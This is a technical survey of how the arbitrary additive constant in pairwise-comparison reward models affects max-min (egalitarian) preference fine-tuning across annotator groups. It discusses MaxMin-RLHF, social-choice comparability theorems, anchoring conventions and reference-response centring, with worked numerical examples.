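# Setting the zero point of group rewards in worst-off (max-min) preference fine-tuning

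## Reward models, groups and the worst-off objective

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training that adjusts a language model towards the responses people prefer. It uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People differ in what they pick, so a model that pleases the majority can serve a smaller group badly. One remedy, drawn from egalitarian ideas in political philosophy and welfare economics, is to learn a separate reward function for each group, then train the model to make the lowest expected reward among the groups as high as possible. This is called the max-min, maximin or egalitarian objective.

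Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards across groups, which pairwise comparisons of responses alone do not allow. They show how much better a group finds one response than another, but not how well off the group is to begin with. Each group's reward therefore contains an arbitrary additive constant, and a different constant can change which group counts as worst off and which model training produces. An anchor is the number subtracted from a group's value before comparing it with the others, to give that group a definite zero point.

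### From comparisons to rewards

The usual procedure, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set it out, starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example responses. The model generates two responses, y and y', to a prompt x, and a labeller marks the preferred one. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score r(x, y) that accounts for the labellers' choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects scores to choices:

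P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset.

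If developers fit a single reward to everyone's comparisons, it averages over disagreements. Chakraborty and colleagues show that it fits a mixture of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose that four fifths of the labellers prefer y to y' with probability 0.9, and the rest with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the fitted reward is about one point higher for y than for y'. A uniform population with a mild preference for y could produce the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't reveal the split. Fitting a separate reward r_u(x, y) to each group u's comparisons keeps the disagreement visible.

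The next step changes the language model itself. Seen mathematically, the model is a policy π, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and the model as it stood before this step is the reference policy π_ref. With a single reward, developers look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is an average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on responses that were improbable under π_ref. The penalty discourages the new model from abandoning what it learned earlier, and the positive number β sets its strength.

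*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) restates the known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The smaller β is, the more the policy concentrates on high-reward responses and the further it moves from π_ref.

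With several groups, each has a group value V_u(π), its expected reward under π averaged over prompts and responses. The max-min version of the objective, with anchors a_u written in, is then to maximise

min over u of [V_u(π) − a_u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Setting every a_u to zero gives the plain form, which takes the learned rewards at face value.

### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Take any group reward r_u(x, y) and add to it an arbitrary function C_u(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

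σ([r_u(x, y) + C_u(x)] − [r_u(x, y') + C_u(x)]) = σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y')).

The constant cancels, so the two rewards predict the same choices, and any dataset of comparisons has the same probability under both. Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error in the estimated reward differences but does not help determine the constant.

The function C_u(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but averaging over prompts reduces it to one number, c_u, which is added to V_u(π) for every policy π. Comparing groups by their average values therefore leaves one unknown per group to settle, whereas protecting the worst-off group separately on each prompt would leave one for each combination of group and prompt.

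When developers use a single reward, the constant C(x) doesn't affect the resulting policy. In the solution above, it multiplies the weight of every response to x by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), and the rescaling removes that factor. The constants also have no effect in a weighted sum of group rewards, because they add up to a term that doesn't depend on the policy. The constant matters when a non-linear operation comes between the rewards and the objective. Wang and colleagues make this point about a non-linear transformation of a single reward, and taking the minimum over groups is also non-linear.

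Multiplying a group's reward does change the model's predictions. Doubling it turns a one-point lead into a two-point lead and raises the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%, which the data can contradict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons therefore determine the size of a point, which is one unit of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing). It is a further, debatable assumption that a point means as much to one group as to another. A group that picks its favourite 95% of the time has a reward gap of about 2.9 points. Another group might care just as much but pick its favourite only 70% of the time, because its members read carelessly or disagree among themselves, and its gap would be about 0.8 points.

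### Three rules and what each requires

This topic involves two kinds of comparison between people, of levels and of units. Levels are comparable when it makes sense to say that one person is better off than another. Units are comparable when it makes sense to say that one person gains more from a change than another loses. Either can be comparable without the other. For example, suppose two hikers start at different, unrecorded heights and each reports how many metres they have climbed since breakfast. Because both use metres, we can tell who climbed more, but we can't tell who is higher without knowing where they started.

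Three well-known rules turn several people's values into one ranking. The sum ranks options by the total of those values, and the max-min rule ranks them by the lowest. The Nash product, named after John Nash and taken from bargaining theory, multiplies each person's gain over a fixed baseline. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) define the Nash product only for options that leave everyone strictly better off than the baseline does, so it doesn't rank the others.

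To compare the three rules, suppose Ana and Ben must share one policy, P or Q, and the baseline is a third policy, R. There is a single prompt, and each policy has one fixed response to it. Ana's values are 0 for R, 4 for P and 2 for Q. Ben's are 0, 1 and 2.5. The table gives the winner under each rule, with the winner's score first, when Ben's values are unchanged, raised by 10 or tripled. Ana's values stay the same.

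| Ben's values | Sum | Lowest value | Product of gains over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R 0, P 1, Q 2.5 | P, 5 to 4.5 | Q, 2 to 1 | Q, 5 to 4 |
| Plus 10: R 10, P 11, Q 12.5 | P, 15 to 14.5 | P, 4 to 2 | Q, 5 to 4 |
| Times 3: R 0, P 3, Q 7.5 | Q, 9.5 to 7 | P, 3 to 2 | Q, 15 to 12 |

The shift does not change the ranking by sums, because it raises both totals by 10, but the rescaling reverses it. Both changes reverse the max-min ranking. Q has the higher Nash product in every case, because subtracting the value of R cancels the shift and the rescaling multiplies both products by three.

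Adding a constant to all of Ben's rewards is a problem for reward models because it doesn't change the choices they predict. With or without an added 10, his rewards predict that he picks Q's response over P's 82% of the time, so the first two rows of the table fit his choices equally well. Tripling his rewards would raise that figure to 99%, and his actual choices would show whether this was right.

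Max-min picks Q, Ben's favourite, when the constant added to his values is less than 1, and P, Ana's favourite, when it is more than 1. With a large enough constant, Ana is the worst off under every policy, so max-min maximises her reward and ignores Ben's. A large enough negative constant has the reverse effect. An objective meant to protect whoever is doing badly can therefore serve the same person under every policy, and who that is depends on an arbitrary constant.

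The Nash product is robust only if the baseline is a policy, because a policy's value changes when the rewards change. If Ben's baseline were fixed at 0 instead, adding 10 to his rewards would give P a product of 44 and Q a product of 25, and the choice would flip. Rescaling also matters when the objective includes a KL penalty, because multiplying the product by three makes the penalty smaller relative to it, even though the product still ranks policies the same way. Developers who use the sum of the logarithms of the gains avoid this, because rescaling only adds a constant to that sum.

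### The social-choice results

Economists developed this classification for a different purpose. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow showed that if a rule for social decisions uses only individual rankings and meets a few mild conditions, there is one person whose strict preferences it always follows. Arrow's framework excludes comparisons of welfare between people. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had considered only the two extremes, full comparability and none, and set out to study the cases in between. His book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) has chapters on comparability and on cardinality, the question of whether differences in a person's utility have meaning.

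D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give the statement closest to the present problem. They describe what a planner knows by listing the changes to people's utility functions that must leave the social ranking unchanged. If only units are comparable, the planner may replace each person i's utility u_i with α_i + β u_i, where β is positive and the same for everyone and each α_i can be any number. If only levels are comparable, the planner may apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility, which preserves who is above whom but can change the size of every gap. Group rewards from the Bradley-Terry model fit the units-only case if one accepts a point of log-odds as the common unit.

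They then prove that only the sum meets four conditions. The ranking of two options must depend only on how people fare under those two. An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. Exchanging people's names must make no difference. Finally, the ranking must not change when each person's utility is shifted separately and all utilities are rescaled by a common factor. Replacing this last condition with its counterpart for level comparability, and adding two more, singles out leximin, a refinement of max-min that compares the worst-off first and, if they tie, moves on to the next worst-off. The two added conditions are that people who are indifferent between all the options must have no influence, and that the rule must not be the mirror image of leximin, which favours the best-off. Neither the sum nor leximin meets the comparability condition used to derive the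 other.

The theorem about the sum counts against using max-min on group rewards. It covers rules that must work for every possible set of utility functions, which is more than one fine-tuning run requires. But it shows that a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group, and has only comparisons, must either collect other information about levels or let the ranking of two policies depend on something besides those two. Using the group's value under a third policy as an anchor does the latter. Replacing r_u(x, y) with r_u(x, y) + C_u(x) raises both V_u(π) and the anchor by c_u, so the difference between them stays the same.

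Even with a common zero, people's scales still need a common unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers show in the same paper that if each person's unit can vary separately, knowing that everyone's scale starts at the same unspecified point adds nothing. A rule that ignores separate rescalings must then also ignore separate shifts, and the only such rules that meet their independence and unanimity conditions are dictatorial. The last row of the table shows a milder version of this problem. Ana and Ben both start from zero, but the max-min result still reverses when Ben's unit changes.

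Later authors extended the scheme. *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (Roberts, 1980) treats measurability and comparability together, and *Utility in Social Choice* (Bossert and Weymark, 2004) surveys the field. Roberts (2006) cautioned that even a planner who can compare both levels and differences has to use rules that are insensitive to a range of distributional questions. None of this work explains where the comparisons should come from. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), Caradonna and Raines give a partial answer for units. They prove that choosing a suitable common unit determines each person's utility up to an additive constant, but they do not claim that the resulting numbers measure what anyone feels. These utilities therefore have a unit but no zero, like group rewards under the Bradley-Terry model.

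### Candidate anchors

The proposals for supplying the zero, or for managing without one, are these:

- Developers can fix it by convention, either keeping whatever constant training happened to produce or shifting each group's reward so that, for instance, its average over some dataset is zero.
- They can use a reference response, so that a group's zero is the reward it gives to one chosen reply, such as the canned refusal that Wang and colleagues use when scoring harmlessness.
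- They can use a disagreement point, the value that each group would receive if the groups reached no agreement.
- They can start from each group's own best policy and measure the group's regret, the gap between the value that policy would give it and the value it actually gets.
- They can ask people to rate single responses as good or bad, which puts the zero where either label is equally likely.
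- They can avoid reward levels altogether and choose a rule, such as the sum, whose ranking does not depend on where each group's zero lies.

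## Leaving the constant to training or fixing it by convention

The easiest way to set the zero point requires no data beyond the preference comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues brought the max-min rule to preference fine-tuning with MaxMin-RLHF, which compares the learned group rewards without adjusting them.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Developers often don't know which annotators belong together, so the method begins by sorting them. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing an unknown grouping and refitting the models that depend on it. The developers choose the number of groups, give each group a pretrained reward model, and repeat two steps:

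1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that annotator's recorded choices most probable. This probability is the product of σ(r_u(x, chosen) − r_u(x, rejected)) over all of the annotator's comparisons.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the comparisons of the annotators who are now in the group.

Once this procedure converges, language model training begins. Each iteration estimates every group's value V_u under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest value, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The next iteration estimates the values again, because a different group may now have the lowest value.

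Both EM steps use only differences in reward, so the additive constants do not affect the sorting, and reward training does not move them towards any particular value. If the last layer of a reward model adds a bias b to every score, b cancels from every difference and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The bias therefore keeps its initial value unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero.

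The policy update ignores the constant too. To raise a group's expected reward, algorithms such as PPO follow an estimate of the gradient E[r_u(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]. Adding C_u(x) to the reward adds this term for each prompt:

C_u(x) Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = C_u(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = 0.

The sum of the probabilities is always one, so its gradient is zero. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, removes the constant from every single sample. In the form given in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and gives response k the advantage

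A_k = (r_k − r̄) / (s + ε),

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled responses' rewards and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The "group" in the algorithm's name is this set of responses, not a set of people. Adding C_u(x) raises r_k and r̄ equally, so A_k stays the same.

The constant therefore affects only the choice of the group with the lowest value. A large enough constant has the same effect here as it had on Ana and Ben. The algorithm picks the same group in every iteration, so MaxMin-RLHF becomes ordinary single-reward training for that group. Nothing in the training curves would look wrong, because the lowest group value would keep rising.

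Normalising rewards during the update doesn't solve this. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces GRPO's mean and standard deviation with running ones for each preference group, to balance the groups' influence on the policy. With pass/fail rewards, standard GRPO weights a group by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is its pass rate, so a group with a 50% pass rate gets a weight of 0.5 and one with a 10% pass rate gets 0.3. The correction removes this imbalance, but the method isn't a max-min method. Its normalised rewards could not support one, because subtracting each group's running mean leaves every group with an average near zero, however well or badly the policy serves it.

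### What the experiments measured

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, using film reviews. In their simulated preference data, 80% came from a majority that wanted positive sentiment and 20% from a minority that wanted short responses. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short.

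The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. Each of three datasets, P1 to P3, combined two groups with opposed instructions. EM inferred which group each of 60 simulated users belonged to, and on P1 it placed every user correctly after the fourth iteration. The single-reward baselines pooled the two groups at different ratios. On P1 at a ratio of 10:1, the pooled reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

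GPT-4 then compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts, once from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won.

| Dataset (first group / second group) | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (for schoolchildren / for PhD students) | 57.50 / 60.00 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 55.11 / 45.08 |
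| P2 (concise / informative) | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 53.96 / 45.98 |
| P3 (friendly / unfriendly) | 57.78 / 55.56 | 55.85 / 52.62 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

The second group gains 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 baseline on all three datasets. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users as evenly divided when EM runs, so the 1:1 column is the closer comparison. The gains there are 2 to 8 points. With one judgement on each of 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points. The results support training on separate rewards when one group dominates the data, but they provide much less evidence about the max-min rule itself.

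These win rates measure each group's preference for the new model over a fixed reference, the original Tulu2-7B. Adding a constant to a group's reward wouldn't change them. The training objective compares the learned group values directly, without such a reference, and neither the method section nor the appendix on the experiments mentions centring or rescaling the rewards first. Two reward models that start from similar weights may end up with similar constants, which would explain why the method worked here. But the published tables don't give the learned group values, so a reader can't check this.

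In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF with smaller minorities. In their main film-review test, the majority wanted short responses and the minority wanted a mixture of positive sentiment (70%) and brevity (30%). A formula gave each response a "gold" score for each group, and the preference labels recorded which of two responses scored higher. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's mean gold score was 0.673 when the minority supplied 20% of the data and 0.590 when it supplied 1%. Their method, which learns features shared by all groups from the whole dataset, raised these means to 0.725 and 0.687. A policy trained directly on the gold scores reached 0.808.

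They attribute MaxMin-RLHF's shortfall to a lack of minority data. The constant is a second possible cause. The labels record only the order of each pair, so they lose the levels of the gold scores. The max-min policy trained on gold scores therefore compares real levels, while MaxMin-RLHF compares levels that include arbitrary constants. More comparisons would not close the part of the gap due to these constants, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. On a set of school mathematics problems, MaxMin-RLHF's minority score did not rise steadily with the minority's share. It was 0.239 at 1%, 0.137 at 5%, 0.194 at 10% and 0.317 at 15%. Shifting constants could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary variation between training runs. The shared-feature method scored higher than MaxMin-RLHF at the three smallest shares and lower at 15% and 20%.

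### From a lowest reward of zero to a shared constant

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) treats the zero point differently in two versions. Both versions use linear rewards, r_u(x, y) = θ_u · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known list of numerical features of the prompt and response, and θ_u is the list of weights group u puts on them. The features can be, for instance, the output of a pretrained model without its last layer.

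The 2024 version sets each group's lowest reward on each prompt to zero. For a policy π that gives one fixed response π(x) to each prompt, its worst-off objective is

E_x min over u of [r_u(x, π(x)) − min over y of r_u(x, y)].

Any constant C_u(x) cancels inside the brackets. Zhong and colleagues describe the zero as the least a person would accept, and they note that the reward under a reference policy could be used instead.

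The subtraction makes the error bound depend on how well the comparisons cover the policies that give each group its worst response, as well as the best policy. This condition is demanding because few datasets contain many comparisons involving terrible responses.

In the 2026 revision, Zhong and colleagues drop the subtraction. They add one shared constant, C_0, to every group's linear reward and maximise the lowest group average reward, min over u of E_x[r_u(x, π(x))]. The error bound then requires coverage of only the best policy. They note that a different C_0 may change which policy maximises welfare.

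That remark applies to the Nash product, the objective that the paper mainly studies. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben's values were 4 and 1 under P and 2 and 2.5 under Q. With a baseline of zero, Q has the higher product, 5 to 4. Adding 3 to every value gives P the higher product, with 7 × 4 = 28 against 5 × 5.5 = 27.5 for Q. The max-min choice stays the same because a shared constant raises every group's value equally. Only a difference between the groups' constants can change it, and a single C_0 fixes this difference at zero by assumption.

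An example from the revised paper shows what happens when the assumption fails. Two groups judge three responses, A, B and C. Group 1's rewards are 1, ½ and 0, and group 2's are 0, ½ and 1. Among the three responses, max-min picks B, which gives both groups ½, whereas A and C each leave one group with 0. Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards makes them 1, 1½ and 2 but doesn't change any predicted comparison. The lowest reward is now 1 for A, ½ for B and 0 for C, so max-min picks A, which is group 1's favourite and group 2's least favourite.

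### How much the constants leave open

Suppose developers could set the anchors a_u to any numbers. Two short derivations show which policies they could then make the max-min rule select.

Without a KL penalty, max-min can select any weakly Pareto-optimal policy, and only such policies, depending on the anchors. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes every group strictly better off. Take such a policy, π₀, and set each anchor to a_u = V_u(π₀). The lowest value of V_u(π₀) − a_u is then zero. Another policy π could score above zero only if V_u(π) > V_u(π₀) for every group, which is impossible because π₀ is weakly Pareto-optimal. So π₀ has the highest score, possibly in a tie. Conversely, if a policy isn't weakly Pareto-optimal, some alternative raises every group's value and therefore has a higher minimum under any anchors. In the three-response example, max-min selects A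 with anchors of 1 and 0, B with anchors of ½ and ½, and C with anchors of 0 and 1.

The KL penalty narrows the set of possible winners but leaves the same kind of freedom. Choose any non-negative group weights w_u that add up to one, and let π_w be the policy

π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(Σ_u w_u r_u(x, y) / β),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the known single-reward solution applied to a weighted sum of the group rewards, so π_w maximises Σ_u w_u V_u(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Now set a_u = V_u(π_w). For every policy π,

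min over u of [V_u(π) − a_u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
≤ Σ_u w_u [V_u(π) − a_u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
≤ Σ_u w_u [V_u(π_w) − a_u] − β KL(π_w ‖ π_ref)
= −β KL(π_w ‖ π_ref).

The first inequality holds because a minimum never exceeds a weighted average, and the second because π_w is the best policy for the weighted sum. The last line is the max-min score of π_w, so no policy scores higher.

Conversely, minimax duality implies that every winner has this form. The minimum over groups equals the minimum weighted average over all possible weights. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so the order of maximising over policies and minimising over weights does not matter. For given weights, the best policy is then π_w, and the anchors affect only which weights the minimisation selects. The result assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, which a real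 network only approximates.

With k groups, leaving the constants free leaves k − 1 numbers undecided, because raising all the constants by the same amount changes nothing. Leaving the group weights free also leaves k − 1 numbers undecided, because the weights must add up to one. A developer who accepts whatever constants training produced has in effect trained on a weighted sum without choosing the weights. In MaxMin-RLHF, a group's weight corresponds roughly to the share of iterations in which the algorithm picks that group.

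A small constant can have a large effect on these weights. In the three-response example, suppose β = 1 and the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often. With no added constant, both groups have a weight of ½ and the weighted rewards of the three responses are equal, so the best policy is the reference policy. Adding any constant above about 0.32 to group 2's rewards gives group 1 all the weight, and the policy then picks A about 51% of the time, B 31% and C 19%. A reward difference of 0.32 between two responses is small, corresponding to a preference of only 58% to 42%.

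### Averaging over prompts before taking the minimum

The two versions by Zhong and colleagues also differ in when they take the minimum. The 2024 objective takes it on each prompt and then averages, while the 2026 objective, like that of MaxMin-RLHF, first averages each group's rewards over prompts. Taking the minimum first makes the constant on every prompt matter, unless something cancels it, as subtracting the lowest reward does.

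Suppose that two equally common prompts each have the responses A, B and C from before, with the same rewards. Training happens to add 1 to group 2's rewards on the first prompt and subtract 1 on the second. These constants cancel in the averaged objective, so answering B to both prompts is optimal under it. Applying max-min to each prompt separately, without an anchor, selects A on the first prompt and C on the second, so each group gets its least favourite response on one of the two prompts.

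Averaging has its own weaknesses. It lets a good result on one prompt make up for a bad one on another, so answering A and then C ties with answering B twice. In practice, an algorithm also has to estimate the average from a limited sample of prompts. If C_u(x) varies a lot between prompts, the group that looks worst off can depend on which prompts are in the sample.

### The case for a convention

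A convention sets the constant explicitly instead of leaving it to accidents of training. The most principled convention uses linear rewards, θ_u · φ(x, y). If the comparisons cover every direction in which the features can vary, they determine θ_u completely, so there is no constant left to choose. Every group has the same zero, which is the reward of a hypothetical response whose features are all zero. Zhong and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues both use linear rewards.

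Sharing features between groups also improves the estimates. Zhong and colleagues assume that the groups' weights lie in a common space of r dimensions, far fewer than the d features. With n comparisons per group, the error bound is of order √(d/n) when each group is fitted separately. Sharing reduces it to about √(r²/n) when r² is much smaller than both d and the number of groups. In a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine responses, they trained one policy to maximize the Nash product and another on a single pooled reward. Measured by the groups' true rewards, the Nash policy came closer to the best achievable result for the worst-off group.

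Other conventions don't require a linear model. Developers can remove the bias term from the last layer of each reward model, so that groups can't start with different biases. They can also add regularisation, which penalises large parameters. If the reward model has one free parameter for each response, the smallest parameters that fit a given set of differences have a mean of zero, because shifting a list of numbers to a mean of zero minimises the sum of their squares. After training, developers can shift each group's rewards so that the mean or the lowest reward is zero, or rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

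None of these requires asking annotators further questions, and an outside auditor can repeat the calculation from the same rewards. Setting the mean or the lowest reward to zero also removes the additive constant left by random initialisation, which is clearly better than accepting whatever constant training produced.

### Whether a convention reflects welfare

A convention that sets the anchor using only comparisons and features can't determine whether one group is better off than another. Suppose one group finds every response helpful and another finds every response insulting, but both rank the responses in the same order and with the same firmness. Their comparisons have the same distribution, so any such convention gives both groups the same anchor and rates them equally well off under every policy. If a convention rates two groups differently, the difference comes from something other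 than how well off they are.

For linear rewards, the constant depends on where the features have their zero. Suppose the responses A, B and C have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), group 1 puts all its weight on the first feature, and group 2 puts all its weight on the second. This reproduces the earlier rewards, and max-min picks B. Now suppose 1 is added to the second feature of every response, as a bias in an earlier layer of the network might do. The differences between responses stay the same, so both sets of features fit the comparisons equally well. But group 2's rewards rise by 1, and max-min picks A. Removing the bias from the last layer doesn't prevent this, because the constant is now in the features.

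Mukherjee and colleagues mention an earlier formulation that shifts the value functions by a fixed bias vector ν. They omit ν for clarity and state that their results remain valid with it. With a single reward, subtracting ν from the features lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. With several groups, it lowers group u's value by θ_u · ν, which can differ between groups, so the choice to include ν can change which group is worst off.

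A lemma in the same paper can't hold for every choice of constants. It equates the worst-off group with the group whose Gibbs distribution, proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r_u(x, y)/β), has the highest entropy averaged over prompts. Adding a constant to a group's reward doesn't affect this entropy, because the constant cancels from the Gibbs distribution, but it can change which group has the lowest value.

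Suppose the reference policy picks two responses equally often and β = 1. Group 1's rewards are 2 and 0, and group 2's are 1 and 0. The Gibbs distributions are then 88% to 12% for group 1 and 73% to 27% for group 2, so group 2 has the higher entropy. Adding 10 to both of group 2's rewards leaves these distributions unchanged, so choosing the worst-off group by entropy would still select group 2. But group 2's lowest reward is now 10 and group 1's highest is 2, so group 1 is worst off under every policy. The lemma therefore needs a further assumption that fixes the constants. So does the bound on the number of comparisons the method needs, because it depends on the gap between the groups' entropies. Entropy would also be a strange measure of disadvantage, since it doesn't depend on how well the trained policy serves the group.

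Scaling the learned rewards raises a different difficulty because we must choose which responses to include in the calculation. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, to the example. Group 1 gives it a reward of ½, and group 2 hates it and gives it −2. The table shows which response max-min picks before and after D is added, with the winner's lowest group value listed first and the runner-up's second.

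| Convention, applied to each group | A, B and C only | With D included |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward is 0 | B, 0 to −0.5 | A, 0.125 to 0 |
| Lowest reward is 0 | B, 0.5 to 0 | A, 1 to 0.5 |
| Rewards run from 0 to 1 | B, 0.5 to 0 | A, 0.67 to 0.5 |

D never wins, but adding it changes the choice from B to A under all three conventions. Group 2 strongly dislikes D, which lowers the group's mean and minimum rewards and makes every other response look good for it by comparison. Group 1 then counts as the worst off and determines the choice. A group can therefore lose protection because it strongly dislikes a response, even one the policy would never produce.

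A language model's possible responses include every string of text. The response with the lowest reward is probably gibberish or abuse that no annotator compared, so the reward model's score for it is an extrapolation. Stretching rewards to a range of 0 to 1 also discards the reward differences that comparisons do measure. A group that is almost indifferent between its best and worst responses gets the same range as a group whose best and worst responses differ by five log-odds points.

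Someone could defend these scales as a rule of fairness rather than a measure of welfare. On this view, groups have an equal stake in the outcome when their rewards span the same range. The position is coherent, but its defender would have to justify the set of responses used to calculate the range.

Zero has its most natural meaning under the zero-mean convention. If developers compute the mean over responses sampled from the reference policy, on the same prompts they use to compute group values, a group's anchor equals its value under that policy, up to sampling error. Zero is then the value the group would get from the model before preference fine-tuning.

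## Measuring gains over a reference response

Centring each group's rewards on the reference policy's own responses suggests a definition of welfare in place of a bare convention: a group is well off to the extent that it finds the new output better than some named alternative. Developers choose a reference response y_ref(x) for each prompt, and the max-min objective becomes

min over u of E[r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y_ref(x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

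The anchor a_u is group u's average reward for the reference responses. Adding C_u(x) to the group's reward changes the rewards for the new and reference responses equally, so it cancels on each prompt, and the method also works for developers who take the minimum prompt by prompt. Developers can check the remaining difference, the group's gain, against comparisons because it predicts how often members of the group will choose the new response over the reference.

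A group's gain over the reference doesn't show how well the model serves that group. Suppose the old model served one group terribly and another well, and fine-tuning gives them gains of two points and one point. Max-min on gains treats the second group as worse off, even if it remains much better served. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models conditioned to answer as members of a particular group would. It separates how closely a model matches the group's opinions from how much the conditioning improved the match, and recommends reporting the improvement as a diagnostic, "not a fairness verdict". Using gains to decide which group is worst off assumes that the reference is a fair starting point.

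### Centring before there were groups

Developers shifted rewards this way years before anyone used shifted rewards for max-min training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the reward model a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the initial policy's responses, to keep its scale consistent across training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the finished reward model so that the original posters' summaries scored 0 on average. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, does the same with responses written by labellers. Its stated reason is that the reward model's loss doesn't change when every reward shifts by the same amount.

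Each of these projects optimised a single reward, so the shift was a numerical convenience that could not change the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes earlier work as centring rewards for each prompt to lower their variance. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains that subtracting a baseline keeps responses in the same order but can change the variance of the gradients, and therefore the stability of training. With one reward model per group, the same shift helps determine which group the policy serves. If developers centre every group's reward on human-written responses, each group's zero is set by its own rating of those responses.

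Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract from each response's reward the mean reward of k responses to the same prompt, sampled beforehand from the model before reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary PPO, using GPT-4 as the judge and human annotators where GPT-4 was inconsistent or declared a tie. On prompts about helpfulness, its wins exceeded its losses by 2.9 percentage points with k = 1, 14.7 with k = 3 and 18.5 with k = 5.

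Since subtracting a constant can't alter the ideal policy for a single reward, these improvements must come from easier optimisation or from something else in the method. One candidate is a rescaling step, in which Shen and colleagues multiply the gain by the ratio of the running mean of the raw reward to the running mean of the gain. This ratio depends on the arbitrary constant in the raw reward. If raw rewards average 2 and gains average 0.5, the factor is 4, but adding 2 to every raw reward makes it 8, which halves the effective strength of the KL penalty. If the factor were applied to each group separately, the groups' arbitrary constants would again affect the comparison between them, by changing the scale of each group's gains.

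### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues use the reference for more than centring. They begin by asking what fine-tuning should produce, and answer that it should produce responses that are "good" in a yes-or-no sense. If p(good | x, y) is the probability that a person judges y to be good, their target policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) p(good | x, y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this target is the distribution of the reference policy's responses after discarding the bad ones. A smaller β favours good responses more strongly. The known solution to the KL-penalised problem implies that training on a utility u(x, y) reaches this target if u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y).

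A reward model could learn this probability directly if annotators had labelled single responses good or bad. Pairwise comparisons don't provide it, so applying log σ to a Bradley-Terry reward would make the result depend on the unknown constant. For example, two responses with rewards of 0 and 1 are 0.38 apart after the transformation. Adding 5 to both rewards first shrinks the gap to 0.004, while subtracting 5 widens it to 0.99. All three versions fit the comparisons equally well, but the difference between the responses would have almost no effect on training in one version and nearly its full effect in another.

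Wang and colleagues avoid this by calling a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference, so the utility is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref(x))).

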